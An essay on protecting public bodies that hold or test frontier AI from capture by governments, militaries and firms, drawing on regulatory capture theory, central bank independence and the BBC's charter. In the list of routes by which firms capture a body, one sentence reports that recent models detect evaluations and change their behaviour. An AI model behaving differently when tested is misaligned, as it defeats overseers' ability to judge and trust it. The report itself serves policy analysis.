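# How to keep public institutions that hold frontier AI independent

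## What is a public institution holding frontier AI, and who might capture it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A developer trains such a model by running software that gradually adjusts billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the model predicts an enormous body of text and other data well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model, so a thief who copies the weights has, for most purposes, the model. People in the field use the word "compute" for both the specialised chips and the data centres that house and power them.

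A handful of private companies develop most frontier models. Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir, in *Policy 101*, a primer from Harvard's Ash Center, object that these models rest on decades of publicly funded research, and they want governments and nonprofits to own some of the compute, data and models themselves. Other proposals leave the models with the companies and give a public body the means to test them. Both kinds of institution would have a public purpose and hold something valuable, so governments, armed forces and companies would all have reasons to want control of them. Central banks, public broadcasters, national laboratories and research endowments have faced similar pressure for decades, with different protections and uneven success. It is unclear which of those protections would work for an institution that owns or oversees frontier AI.

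### Holding, testing and making rules

In *Foundations for the future*, Charlotte Stix (2021) sorted possible AI institutions into coordinators, analysers, developers and investigators. For studying capture, a coarser division works better, based on what an outsider would gain by taking over the institution.

Some bodies hold capability, meaning that they own or run powerful AI systems or have privileged access to them. *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Yoshua Bengio, 2023) proposes a network of nonprofit laboratories in several democracies that would build AI to defend people against AI systems outside human control. Other bodies test models made by others. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, evaluates frontier models before their developers release them. Still others make binding rules, as the European Union does through its AI Act, which covers AI at every level of risk.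 *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Tony Rost, 2026) compares AISI and the AI Act as working arrangements, classing AISI as "pre-deployment evaluation" and the Act as "comprehensive regulation".

A capability-holding body holds AI itself, while a governing body for AI tests, certifies or regulates other people's AI. The two categories can overlap. For example, a testing institute that receives a model before the public does has privileged access, which makes it slightly like a capability-holding body.

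Captors gain different things from each kind of institution, though. Whoever captures a rule-maker gains the power to compel or forbid, but still depends on someone else for a model to use. Whoever captures a tester gains a favourable verdict, or perhaps early knowledge of what a rival's model can do. Whoever captures a holder gains a working AI they can use the same day. It also helps to settle the design early. Stix argues that institutions are hard to change once they exist, and that governments tend to turn to existing ones when something unexpected happens.

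### What counts as capture

From here on, "capture" means the lasting diversion of an institution from its public purpose to the ends of a government, military or firm. Legal scholars usually mean something narrower. Nicholas Bagley's *Agency Hygiene* (2010) uses the word only for cases where regulated firms use their superior organisation to win favourable decisions from an agency at the expense of a diffuse public.

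Two of Bagley's points also apply to the wider sense of capture. First, capture comes in degrees, since agencies almost never do an interest group's bidding unthinkingly but are rarely immune to its influence. Second, capture is hard to prove. His example is the American agency that oversees pipeline safety. In September 2010 a gas pipeline in California exploded and killed seven people, and over the previous five years pipeline accidents had killed 60 and injured 230. The industry may have captured the agency, but the agency may instead have lacked legal authority, money or competent staff, or preventing every explosion may have cost more than the public would bear. To find out, an investigator would have to know what the industry did, what the agency did, and whether the agency would have acted more zealously without the pressure. The last of these is a counterfactual, and most of the visible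 evidence consists of innocuous meetings, phone calls and emails.

Observers would likewise be unable to tell why an AI testing institute had cleared a model. The model may be safe, the institute may have had too few staff to find a fault, or the developer may have steered the institute toward tests the model would pass.

### Firms

The theory of capture began with firms. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. His argument starts from the power to coerce, which only the state has. An industry can seek four things from a state with that power: a cash subsidy, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products (or in favour of complementary ones), and fixed prices.

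Industries usually prefer other government favours to cash, because cash attracts new firms that take a share. Stigler's example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost the country $5 billion or more a year in higher prices, though $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the refiners just as well. The quota kept the benefit among existing refiners. He predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control entry, and noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Voters resist little because each loses a small amount and has little reason to study the issue, while the firms have much at stake and can offer politicians money and support.

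Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, credit Stigler with changing how economists study regulation, but they find his "as a rule" overstated and his evidence thin. Stigler had shown that American states with shorter rail hauls, where trucks competed hardest with trains, set tighter limits on truck weights in the 1930s. Capture by the railways could explain this, but so could population density, since sparsely populated states have both longer rail hauls and emptier roads, where heavy trucks do less harm. Within a decade or so of the article, the United States also deregulated airlines and trucking and opened them to new entrants, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that industries use the state to keep rivals out. Later economists softened the model so that a regulator balances support from several groups and seldom gives one industry everything.

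The claim that survives is about incentives, and it bears on AI in two ways. First, a strict regulator is not necessarily independent, since expensive licences can benefit established companies by keeping out new competitors. Bengio, who favours regulation, warns that licensing and limits on open release could concentrate power in a few laboratories. Second, a public body with its own model offers a substitute for what the companies sell. AI companies could want a good public model suppressed, just as Stigler's butter producers wanted margarine suppressed.

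Firms have four main routes into such a body.

- Funding. A firm can pay for the body's work directly, or it can press legislators to cut the budget. Bagley notes that a diligent agency may simply find itself overwhelmed after such a cut, with everyone inside still acting in good faith.
- Information. Agencies often depend on what firms tell them and lack the means to read it sceptically. AI makes this worse. Recent models detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, and in Rost's account even full access to weights and training logs does not solve the problem.
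- Hiring. Officials who expect to work in the industry later have a reason to stay on good terms with it, and people who arrive from the industry bring its view of the world.
- Supply. A pipeline inspectorate can buy its gauges from anyone. An AI body may have to get its chips, its data-centre space or the models themselves from the companies it is supposed to be independent of.

### Governments

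A government can get what it wants from an institution without giving it an order, because it usually chooses the leaders and provides the money. Rachel Barkow, a law professor at New York University, collected the American evidence in *Insulating Agencies*, an article in the Texas Law Review (2010). Many US commissions have members with staggered terms, so no president can replace them all at once. Even so, from the 1920s on, presidents who succeeded a president of the other party took only thirteen or fourteen months to get a majority on these commissions, though Bill Clinton and George W. Bush needed about twenty. Once the majority changes, the commission tends to follow the president's priorities. Often the president can also immediately demote the chair, who typically controls the staff and much of the agenda.

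Governments openly dismiss regulators less often than one might expect. Hanretty and Koop (2013), in *Shall the law set them free?*, traced the careers of chief executives at European regulators and found few clear firings. Most chiefs resigned before anyone could push them out. Political departures most often occurred when a chief's term ended and the government declined to reappoint them. A rule against dismissal would not have helped Abel Mateus, who lost his post as head of Portugal's competition authority this way after rows with ministers over his antitrust measures against former state-owned utilities.

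A government can also influence an agency through its budget. Barkow argues that if an agency's request for money has to pass through the president's budget office, the president has a great deal of influence over the agency whether or not he can fire its head. Agencies can also depend on the president in less formal ways. Some send their draft regulations to the White House for review even though they don't have to, because they want to keep the president's goodwill and their access to office space, legal services and help from other agencies.

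### Militaries

A military is part of a government, but it could also capture the institution in its own ways, through secrecy, contracts and emergency powers. Capture theory was developed for civilian regulators and covers little of this, so the argument here rests mostly on reasoning. The history of national laboratories is a better test of it.

Secrecy means fewer people can tell whether an institution still serves its purpose. Bengio wants the laboratories' rules to forbid the pursuit of military dominance. He also wants their defensive methods kept confidential, because an attacker could otherwise design around them, and he expects the laboratories to work closely with national-security agencies. Outsiders would then have trouble checking whether the laboratories kept to the ban.

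A government can capture an institution gradually through contracts or quickly through emergency powers. If a defence ministry becomes the institution's largest customer, managers hire and plan for defence work, and after some years the civilian mission may survive mainly in the charter. Where the law lets a government requisition property or direct production in a crisis, it may be able to override the charter altogether. The government can justify this more easily when the model is more useful.

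Protecting an institution from one kind of capture can expose it to another. A laboratory that turns down government grants to stay independent of ministers may come to depend on company money. Martino Maggetti, a political scientist, suggested that the reverse may hold for regulators, with those that lean on industry being freer from politicians. Hanretty and Koop tested this idea roughly by checking whether regulators were more independent of politicians in countries where business and government have close networks. They found no such effect on their overall measure, though chief executives in those countries did stay in office longer. The trade-off may still exist for a particular institution, but industry ties are not a reliable protection against political influence.

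### Designing against capture

Stigler ended his article by mocking economists who scolded the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring the railways. He wrote that getting a different commission would require changing its political support and rewarding commissioners for something other than serving the railways. He did not explain how to make these changes, but Barkow's article in effect tries to.

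American lawyers traditionally recognise an independent agency by three features. Its heads enjoy for-cause removal, meaning that the president may dismiss them only for stated reasons such as misconduct. A board runs it, and not a single chief. And it need not submit its regulations for cost-benefit review by a White House office. Barkow thinks these features are worth having. In one sample that government auditors examined, White House review led to significant or material changes in eight of twelve rules, and a board with members from both parties is likely to produce a public dissent if the majority goes too far. But all three features deal mainly with the president, while the pressure on many agencies comes from industry, and from one side only. For that she proposes five further "equalizing" factors:

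- a source of funds that does not depend on yearly political approval
- qualifications for appointment, and limits on the jobs officials may take afterwards
- the agency's relations with other federal agencies, which may share or check its powers
- its relations with state authorities, which answer to a different set of politicians
- political tools, such as the ability to publish information that embarrasses the powerful, to recruit influential allies, or to give public advocates a place inside the agency

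As evidence, Barkow compares the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which had the traditional protections, with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had several of the newer features. A review of her article on the legal site Jotwell describes the commission as notoriously ineffective. The commission's record shows that the traditional protections can fail, but Congress had only just created the bureau when Barkow wrote, so she could only predict its success. She also acknowledges that freedom from political pressure is freedom from democratic accountability.

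The political scientist Daniel Carpenter gives statutes a smaller role in explaining agency independence. As Hanretty and Koop summarise his 2001 history of US agencies in the Progressive Era, the agencies that acted independently had built a reputation grounded in broad and diverse networks. On this view, agencies earn their autonomy, and politicians leave them alone because interfering would be politically damaging. This is much more encouraging for old institutions than for new ones. A new AI body starts without a reputation, and that may be when a government or company would find it easiest to influence.

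### Independence on paper and in practice

Roughly speaking, Barkow and Carpenter disagree about how much formal independence matters. Formal independence is the protection an institution has on paper, in law, charter or contract. Actual independence is how far it makes decisions without outside direction in practice. Actual independence can be greater or less than formal independence. Ministers in some countries hold sweeping legal powers that they rarely use, and politicians in others ignore protections that look strong in the statute. *The independence of regulatory authorities* places agencies on a continuum between full autonomy and full dependence, and statutes only partly determine where each agency falls.

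Hanretty and Koop tried to measure how far independence on paper predicts independence in practice. They studied 87 regulatory agencies in 17 Western European countries, across seven sectors: competition, financial markets, energy, telecoms, pharmaceuticals, food safety and the environment. Governments had set up many such agencies hoping for better policy, partly to make their own long-term promises credible.

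For formal independence they used a statistical index built from 22 legal provisions, such as the length of the head's term, the grounds for dismissal and the source of funds. Actual independence is harder to observe, so they inferred it from the careers of 321 chief executives, using two measures from research on central banks. Political vulnerability is the share of changes of government that a change of chief executive followed within six months. Turnover is one divided by the average tenure in years. They put both on a common scale, averaged them, and subtracted the result from one:

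actual independence = 1 − (standardised turnover + standardised vulnerability) / 2

The reasoning is that if chiefs leave often, or whenever governments do, politicians are probably choosing them for compliance. But a docile chief could also keep the job for years. A search for such cases found only 26 chiefs who had served twelve years or more. Eighteen of them worked at agencies where no change of government had been followed by a change of chief, and the biographies of the other eight did not suggest subservience.

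Formal independence did predict actual independence, after allowing for the rule of law and the number of "veto players", the parties or other actors whose agreement a government needs to act. The effect was modest. Raising an agency's formal independence by one standard deviation raised its actual independence by about 0.2, on a scale where the standard deviation was 0.82. The rule of law had by far the largest effect. Raising it by one standard deviation, about the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom, raised actual independence by roughly 0.5, based on the published coefficients.

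After the election of March 2004, the new Greek government replaced the entire board of the country's financial markets regulator. The regulator scored almost 2.25 points below BaFin, its German counterpart. Based on the study's coefficients, moving from the weakest statute in the sample to the strongest would close a little under half of that gap. To overtake BaFin, the Greek regulator would have needed the third-highest formal independence in the sample, and Greece would have needed Norway's level of rule of law.

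Even the modest effect is somewhat fragile. The simple correlation between formal and actual independence was 0.03, almost zero, and the relationship appears only when the model includes the other variables. Perhaps countries whose politicians meddle more also write stronger statutes, which would hide a real effect in the raw numbers. Or the estimate may depend heavily on the choice of model. When departures were counted within nine or twelve months of a change of government instead of six, the result for formal independence narrowly missed statistical significance at the 10 percent level.

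The study also has gaps that matter for AI. It measured independence from politicians, but not from firms or armed forces. Its index leaves out the rule on who appoints the head, which did not fit, and gives very little weight to the source of funds (0.13, against 1.52 for whether the head may hold another public office). The study therefore cannot show whether a better appointment procedure or a secure income would protect an institution. None of the 87 agencies held anything like model weights. The safest reading is that good drafting helps somewhat, and most where courts and politicians already respect the law.

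### The protections

Seven kinds of protection recur among the older institutions, and an AI body could borrow any of them. Each works better against some routes to capture than others. Dependence on a firm that supplies the chips or the model is hard to protect against, because funding can cover its cost and several owners can share it, but no charter can remove it.

| Protection | How it works | Pressure it mainly addresses |
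|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Law, charter or treaty sets the purpose, which gives officials grounds to refuse other work | Redirection by a government or military |
| Appointment and removal | Rules settle who picks the leaders, for how long, who may dismiss them and why, and which jobs they may take next | Political appointments and dismissals; hiring by firms |
| Money | An endowment, a levy or a long-term grant replaces the yearly request for funds | Budget threats; dependence on a corporate donor or a military customer |
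| Legal form | The choice between a ministry unit, a separate agency, a charity and a company determines whose orders bind the body | Direct orders from a government or an owner |
| Operating distance | A university, nonprofit or contractor runs the daily work in place of the owner | Day-to-day interference by a government or military |
| Openness | Publication, audits and outside access let other people see what the body does | Military secrecy; quiet influence by firms |
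| Shared ownership | Several states or funders hold votes, so that none can command alone | Control by any single government, military or firm |

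## What keeps central banks independent?

A central bank issues a country's money and sets the short-term interest rate that drives other borrowing costs. Lower rates tend to raise output and employment for a while but prices for much longer, so a government facing an election has a reason to want them. Most rich democracies have nevertheless handed the decision to officials whom ministers are not allowed to instruct.

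### Why a government would bind itself

In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a problem they called time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce today but the planner will have a reason to drop it later, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Robert Barro and David Gordon (1983) turned this into a small model of monetary policy. The public forms an expectation of inflation, πᵉ, and signs wage contracts on the strength of it. The policymaker then chooses actual inflation, π, so as to minimise a loss:

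loss = ½aπ² − b(π − πᵉ)

The first term is the harm from inflation, and *a* measures how much the policymaker dislikes it. The second term is the benefit of surprise inflation. If prices rise faster than workers expected when they agreed their wages, real wages fall and firms hire more people. The extra output is worth *b* per point of surprise.

When the policymaker acts, expected inflation, πᵉ, is already fixed. The derivative of the loss with respect to π is aπ − b, which equals zero at π = b/a. With a = 1 and b = 4, the policymaker chooses 4% inflation. But the public can do the same calculation, so it expects 4%. Because the inflation surprises nobody, output doesn't rise, and the loss is 8.

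A believable promise of zero inflation would have reduced the loss to zero. But the public should not believe such a promise, because if people expected zero inflation, the policymaker could choose 4% and reduce the loss further, to −8 (a cost of 8 from inflation minus a benefit of 16 from the surprise).

One solution is to give the decision to somebody who dislikes inflation more. A delegate with a = 4 chooses 1% inflation. Output is no lower than before, because people correctly anticipate inflation in both cases, and society's loss, still measured with a = 1, falls to 0.5.

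Kenneth Rogoff, who proposed this kind of delegate in 1985, also found that it can do too little to protect jobs after a shock, such as a jump in oil prices. Shocks arrive after workers and firms have agreed wages, and somebody has to decide how much inflation to tolerate to protect jobs. The formula above leaves out shocks, so the loss needs a slightly different form, ½aπ² + ½y², where y is the gap between output and its normal level. If the public expects zero inflation, a shock would cut output by 5%, and each point of inflation wins back a point of output, then a policymaker with a = 1 allows 2.5% inflation, and output falls by 2.5%. The delegate with a = 4 allows only 1% inflation, and output falls by 4%. By society's measure, which uses a = 1, the loss is 8.5 under the delegate and 6.25 under the other policymaker. Rogoff concluded that the best delegate dislikes inflation more than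 society does, but not infinitely more.

Reputation can also help a government keep inflation low. In Barro and Gordon's model, the public responds to a broken promise by expecting the full 4% inflation the following year. The more the government cares about next year, the lower the inflation rate it can credibly promise. If it values next year at 90% of this one, it can promise about 0.2%. If an election is close and it values next year at only half, the lowest rate it can promise is about 1.3%. This is one argument for officials whose terms run well past the next election.

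Bennett McCallum objected in 1995 that delegation only moves the problem. A government that is tempted to inflate will also be tempted to overrule or replace the delegate. So the arrangement lasts only if taking the power back is difficult or politically damaging, and most central bank protections work by making it more so.

Governments may have less reason to give up control of AI than of monetary policy. In the Barro-Gordon model, a government gains nothing, on average, from keeping control of monetary policy, because the public anticipates the inflation it will create. A government that keeps control of a powerful AI model could gain a great deal even if the public anticipates how it will use the model.

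### The protections at three central banks

Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer (1994) separated goal independence, the freedom to choose one's aims, from instrument independence, the narrower freedom to choose the means to aims set by others. Central bankers usually defend only the narrower kind. Wilkins (2026), in *Central Bank Independence*, defines independence as operational freedom to use lawful tools in pursuit of "a clear publicly-given mandate", with hard accountability attached. (Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, has written at length on when such delegation is legitimate.)

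Real central banks don't fit this definition exactly. The Bank of England comes closest, because the finance minister sets the inflation target, currently 2%, and the Bank chooses the interest rate. In the United States, Congress told the Federal Reserve (the Fed) in 1977 to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, but the Fed itself decided in 2012 that stable prices meant 2% inflation. A treaty makes price stability the primary goal of the European Central Bank (ECB) and lets the ECB define it.

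A narrow mandate gives outsiders a standard for judging a central bank. Wilkins points out that this works much better for interest rates than for financial stability, the other main job of many central banks. Inflation figures come out every month, so a central bank can explain its misses as they happen. When it guards against financial crises, it may wait years to learn whether a weakness mattered, and success often means that no crisis happened. An AI testing body would have the same difficulty, even with a short, clear mandate.

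Long terms also protect a central bank's independence. Fed governors serve fourteen years, and the chair serves four. The president can remove a governor only for cause. One of the seven seats comes up every two years, so a one-term president should normally fill about two. In practice, governors seldom stay the full fourteen years. *Trump can't pack the Fed board with allies now* (Irwin, 2026) notes that seats have turned over much faster in recent decades, especially once a chair or vice chair finishes in that role, and that every early departure gives the president another appointment.

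Members of the ECB's executive board serve one eight-year term, and only the EU's Court of Justice can remove them early, at the request of the ECB's governing bodies. The heads of the national central banks, who vote on ECB policy, can appeal to the same court if they are removed from office. In 2019 the court annulled Latvia's suspension of its central bank governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, during a corruption investigation, because Latvia had not produced enough evidence of serious misconduct. The Bank of England's governor also serves a single eight-year term, but its outside rate-setters have three-year terms that the finance minister may renew. A minister could use the prospect of renewal to influence them, and Hanretty and Koop found that governments decline to reappoint regulators more often than they sack them.

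Central banks also have their own income. The Fed covers its expenses with interest from its bonds and with fees, so Congress does not vote on its yearly budget. It passes any surplus to the Treasury. The ECB got its capital from the national central banks. The Bank of England used to pay for much of its policy work by investing interest-free deposits that commercial banks had to leave with it. Since 2024 it has charged them a levy instead. An AI body could charge a similar levy, but it could not earn profits from issuing money.

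Finally, laws restrict lending to the state. A government that cannot borrow from its central bank has one less reason to capture it. The EU treaties forbid the ECB and the national central banks to lend to governments or buy bonds directly from them, and the Fed may buy Treasury bonds only on the open market. GIS Reports' *The myths of central bank independence*, a sceptical opinion piece, points out that a central bank can still buy the same bonds from investors a little later. According to FinRegRag's *Central Bank Independence*, the Fed's holdings of securities grew from roughly $800 billion to $6.4 trillion between 2005 and 2025, while gross federal debt rose from $7.9 trillion to $39 trillion. The Fed had monetary reasons for these purchases, so the figures are not evidence that the Treasury was giving orders, but they show that a ban on direct lending does not by itself stop a central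 bank from buying government debt on a large scale.

Britain has been fairly open about the limits of its central bank's independence. The Treasury has a legal power to direct the Bank of England in "extreme economic circumstances", subject to Parliament's approval within 28 days, though no government used it in its first quarter-century. The Treasury also covers any losses on the Bank's bond-buying programme. In September 2022 a government budget set off a fire sale of British government bonds, and the Bank had to buy some of them. Biagio Bossone's *Building the bridge between authorities*, published by OMFIF, treats this as evidence that the two institutions had never been as separate as they looked. It recommends that they cooperate under rules written in advance, with published terms and an end date. That seems sensible for an AI body too, because a government will want the body's help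 in an emergency whatever its charter provides.

The three banks differ most in how hard it is to revoke their independence, the problem McCallum raised. A simple majority in Parliament could repeal the Bank of England's independence, and Congress could rewrite the Federal Reserve Act. Changing the ECB's mandate requires every EU member state to agree.

### Independence and inflation

Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) built the index that most later researchers used. They read the central bank laws of 72 countries from 1950 to 1989 and scored each on sixteen provisions, from 0 to 1. Limits on lending to the government made up half the weight, the appointment and dismissal of the governor 20%, and the bank's objectives and its say over policy 15% each. Industrial countries with more legal independence had lower inflation. In developing countries, legal independence did not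 predict inflation, but how often governors were replaced did. Argentina replaced its governor nearly once a year.

Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) published the best-known comparison, which covered sixteen industrial countries from 1955 to 1988 and used a different index that ran up to 4. Germany and Switzerland scored 4 and averaged about 3% inflation. New Zealand scored 1 and averaged 7.6%, and Spain scored 1.5 and averaged 8.5%. Independence had no visible relation to growth or unemployment, so countries seemed able to have low inflation without sacrificing growth or jobs, much as the Barro-Gordon model predicts.

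But sixteen countries is a small sample, and countries do not get their central bank laws at random. Germans remembered the hyperinflation of 1923 and might have kept inflation low under almost any statute. Adam Posen made this objection more specific in two papers, from 1993 and 1995. He argued that a central bank can fight inflation only if a powerful group protects it, and that the financial sector is the group that most dislikes inflation. Where finance is strong, politicians grant the central bank independence and also tolerate high interest rates, so the law and the low inflation have a common cause. Posen measured financial opposition to inflation with proxies, including whether banks could do every kind of financial business and whether the country was a federation. Once he controlled for this opposition, legal independence no longer predicted inflation.

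The proxies are weak because federalism could affect inflation in several ways unrelated to bankers, and none of them measures what the financial sector actually did. Britain offers a cleaner test, because the government announced the Bank of England's independence in May 1997 almost without warning. Mark Spiegel, an economist at the San Francisco Fed, compared ordinary British government bonds with inflation-linked ones and found that investors' expectations of long-run inflation fell by roughly half a percentage point. The City of London's power did not change overnight, so the change in law must have affected at least expectations. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan (2010) pooled 59 studies and found a real effect of independence on inflation, even after correcting for journals' preference for positive results.

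Daron Acemoglu and colleagues (2008) found that inflation fell most after central bank reform in countries with middling constraints on their leaders. The new law changed little where leaders faced few constraints, and countries with many constraints had less of a problem to fix. These findings fit only partly with Hanretty and Koop's results, which suggest that a statute helps most where politicians already respect the law. Both sets of results imply that a good statute is close to useless under a leader whom nothing else restrains.

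Turkey is the usual example of a central bank losing its independence through control of appointments. A 2001 law made price stability the bank's main goal, gave it control of its instruments, barred it from lending to the Treasury and gave the governor a five-year term. In July 2018, as the country moved to a presidential system, a decree let the president appoint the governor directly and removed the guaranteed term. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who held that high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed three governors between July 2019 and March 2021. He dismissed the last, Naci Ağbal, two days after Ağbal raised the main rate to 19%. Ağbal's successor cut it to 14% by the end of that year and later to 8.5%. Annual inflation passed 85% in October 2022. The articles on price stability and the choice of instruments stayed in the law throughout, and the president did not need to change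 them because he controlled who was governor.

### What political pressure does

Turkey is an extreme case, and most pressure stops well short of dismissal. To study the effects of milder pressure, Drechsel (2026), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, used the daily schedules of US presidents from 1933 to 2016. The schedules list more than 800 meetings and calls with Fed officials, 92% of them with the chair. Richard Nixon had 160 of these contacts, while Bill Clinton had 6.

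A president might contact the Fed for advice in a recession, so contact alone doesn't show pressure. Drechsel therefore relied on an episode that historians already understood. Nixon wanted low interest rates before the 1972 election and met the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, 17 times in each of the last two quarters of 1971. Drechsel put the number of contacts into a statistical model with interest rates, prices and other economic data. He then looked for shocks in which contacts rose, interest rates fell and prices rose, and required that such a shock be the main cause of the spike in contacts in late 1971.

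In Drechsel's model, ten extra contacts between the president and Fed officials in a quarter were associated with an immediate cut of one percentage point in interest rates, and with prices 4% higher after several years. By Drechsel's rough calculation, pressure half as strong as Nixon's, kept up for six months, raises prices by about 7% over the following decade. Output and unemployment did not improve. An ordinary rate cut did raise activity in the same model, so political pressure seems to have worse results than normal easing. Drechsel's explanation is that people notice the pressure and come to expect more inflation.

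The method assumes part of the result, because a shock counts as political pressure only if prices rise at first. The findings are the size and persistence of that rise and the lack of any gain in output. The results also depend heavily on Nixon's pressure on the Fed, although they are similar when Drechsel adds Lyndon Johnson's pressure in the 1960s.

Baretti, Collodel and Zacché (2026), in *Jawboning the Fed*, studied public pressure on the Fed. They had three language models sort 11,696 Reuters articles from 1988 to 2025 and kept the events on which at least two of the three agreed. After an official publicly pushed for lower rates, investors' forecasts of the Fed's near-term rate fell by about one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point), equivalent to a 4% higher chance of a standard quarter-point cut. There was no effect beyond three months, and expected inflation did not change.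 The effect was larger when the Fed's board was politically aligned with the administration, which suggests that investors were reacting to the politics as well as to the economic news.

Drechsel does find a strong effect on inflation expectations, but under different conditions. Baretti and colleagues measured market prices on the day of a public remark, in a period when the Fed already had a reputation for resisting. Drechsel's effect builds slowly and comes mostly from private meetings in the 1970s with a chair who gave in. Together, the studies suggest that complaints do little harm while people expect the central bank to ignore them.

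### The Federal Reserve in 2025 and 2026

President Donald Trump has tested that expectation harder than any recent president. He wanted lower interest rates and repeatedly attacked the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, for not delivering them. The law does not let a president dismiss a governor over interest rates, and the administration has mainly alleged personal misconduct.

In August 2025 Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, a Fed governor whose term runs to 2038, over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before joining the Fed, which she denies. In January 2026 the Justice Department served the Fed with grand jury subpoenas over Chair Powell's Senate testimony about a costly renovation of the Fed's headquarters. In *Statement by Federal Reserve Chair Jerome H. Powell*, Powell (2026) said the case was part of "the administration's threats and ongoing pressure" and was not really about the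 testimony.

The case backfired, at least for a while. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, blocked a committee vote on Kevin Warsh, Trump's choice to succeed Powell, until a federal prosecutor agreed to drop the investigation (OPB, *Senate confirms Kevin Warsh as next chair of the Federal Reserve*, 2026). The Senate confirmed Warsh in May, 54 to 45. Powell then broke with custom by staying on as an ordinary governor, a seat he can keep until January 2028. He cited the administration's legal actions as his reason (Brown, *DOJ says it won't reopen probe into Fed's Powell*, 2026). In September the Fed's own inspector general found no evidence that Powell had committed a crime, though the renovation had cost more than twice the first estimates and the Fed had managed it poorly. The attorney general declined to reopen the case.

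In September the Fed raised rates by a quarter of a point, its first increase in three years, although critics had expected Warsh to do as Trump wished and Senator Elizabeth Warren had called him a "sock puppet". *What the Fed's interest rate hike reveals about Warsh, Trump and inflation* (CBS News, 2026) describes Warsh as open to further increases. *Trump backs Fed's Warsh following rate hike* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Trump criticised the decision but not Warsh. The increase is hard to reconcile with the view that the Fed has been captured, although it is only one decision, investors had expected it, and the chair has only one of twelve votes.

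The pressure on Cook has continued since June, when the Supreme Court blocked her removal while her lawsuit proceeds. In October Trump set up a committee to consider whether there is cause to dismiss her. Its members are his chief economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, and two other Trump picks. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that Cook has refused to appear and that her lawyer calls the panel a façade for a decision already made. The hearing is now due on 14 December, according to EconoTimes' *Cook’s Lawyer Says She Will Skip White House Hearing Under Current Terms* (2026).

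As of early December 2026, Warsh chairs a seven-member board, but Powell, Cook, Michael Barr and Philip Jefferson still form a majority. Irwin counts all four as holdovers from the Biden years, and he expects the Democrats, who won the Senate in November, to block any replacement who looks too close to the White House.

*Kevin Warsh Inherits a Fed Board He Cannot Reshape* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reproduces a post in which Nick Timiraos of the *Wall Street Journal* called the earlier checks "piecemeal". Those checks were Tillis's blockade, Powell's choice to stay, and the court rulings. Statute made each possible, since the Senate must confirm governors and a governor's term is separate from the chair's. But somebody had to use those powers at some personal sacrifice. A different senator, or a chair who preferred to retire, could have given the president a friendlier board by the summer. It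 would be risky to assume that a new AI body will have people willing to do the same.

### Closeness to banks

If Posen is right that central banks need the financial sector's support, independence from ministers could require closeness to banks. The Fed has close ties to them. Commercial banks in each region elect six of the nine directors of each of the Fed's twelve regional banks, including three expressly to represent the banks. In 2008 Stephen Friedman chaired the New York Fed's board while sitting on the board of Goldman Sachs, which had just come under the Fed's supervision. He bought more Goldman shares while he held both positions, and resigned as chairman in May 2009 after the press reported the purchases. The political scientist Christopher Adolph studied central bankers' careers in *Bankers, Bureaucrats, and Central Bank Politics* (2013) and found that those who came from private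 finance tended to deliver lower inflation than those from government.

Whether independence caused any of this is much less clear. The Fed's regional boards date from 1913, decades before its 1951 agreement with the Treasury freed it to set interest rates. The Bank of England belonged to private shareholders until 1946. When it gained control of interest rates in 1997, the government announced that the Bank would lose responsibility for supervising banks, which it regained only in 2013. Independence probably does remove a check, because a minister who thinks supervisors have become too lenient with banks can no longer simply order them to be stricter.

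A central bank's closeness to bankers does the least harm when it sets interest rates, because bankers who lobby against inflation are mostly asking it to do its job. But when it supervises banks, they want lighter rules and fewer inspections. AI companies would want similar leniency from a body that tests their models. They might value its approval, but they would lose money whenever it withheld approval, so the body could not count on these companies, its best-organised constituency, to defend it when it was strict.

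## What keeps public broadcasters independent?

A public broadcaster makes radio, television and online programmes for a public purpose, mostly with public money. Its news reaches millions of voters, so a governing party gains from friendly coverage, and the same party usually decides the broadcaster's funding. A government could also keep gaining from control of an AI body, which in this respect would resemble a broadcaster more than a central bank.

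Independent public broadcasters are rare. Demos, a British think tank, told a parliamentary committee that 512 of 606 public or state media outlets worldwide counted as captured or controlled in 2025, a figure from the media scholar Marius Dragomir. The count includes state channels in dictatorships that were never meant to be independent, so it doesn't measure how often legal protections fail.

### The BBC's charter

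The British Broadcasting Corporation (BBC) exists under a Royal Charter, which the monarch grants on the advice of ministers. The charter sets the BBC's mission and governance, and an agreement with the government adds detail. Parliament debates a new charter but does not have to pass it as a law. Each charter expires, usually after about ten years, and the current one ends on 31 December 2027. According to *Britain's Story* (2025), the UK government's consultation paper on the next charter, the BBC would cease to exist at midnight that day if the charter were not replaced.

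Most of the BBC's money comes from the licence fee, now £180 a year. A household must pay it if anyone there watches live television on any channel or uses the BBC's streaming service. The BBC therefore does not have to compete with hospitals and schools each year for tax revenue. But ministers set the fee. In October 2010, after talks that took only days, they froze it for six years and made the BBC take over the cost of its World Service from the Foreign Office. In 2015 they passed the cost of free licences for people over 75 to the BBC, and in 2022 they froze the fee for another two years.

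*Public service media*, Born and Lewis's British Academy comparison of eleven countries, reports that the BBC's licence fee revenue was £1.3 billion lower in real terms in 2023/24 than in 2012/13. Ministers caused only part of that fall, since many households have stopped paying. Still, BBC managers know when the next funding settlement will come and who will decide it, which gives them a reason to avoid quarrels in the years before. It is hard to establish whether they soften their coverage, for the same reasons that Bagley found regulatory capture hard to prove.

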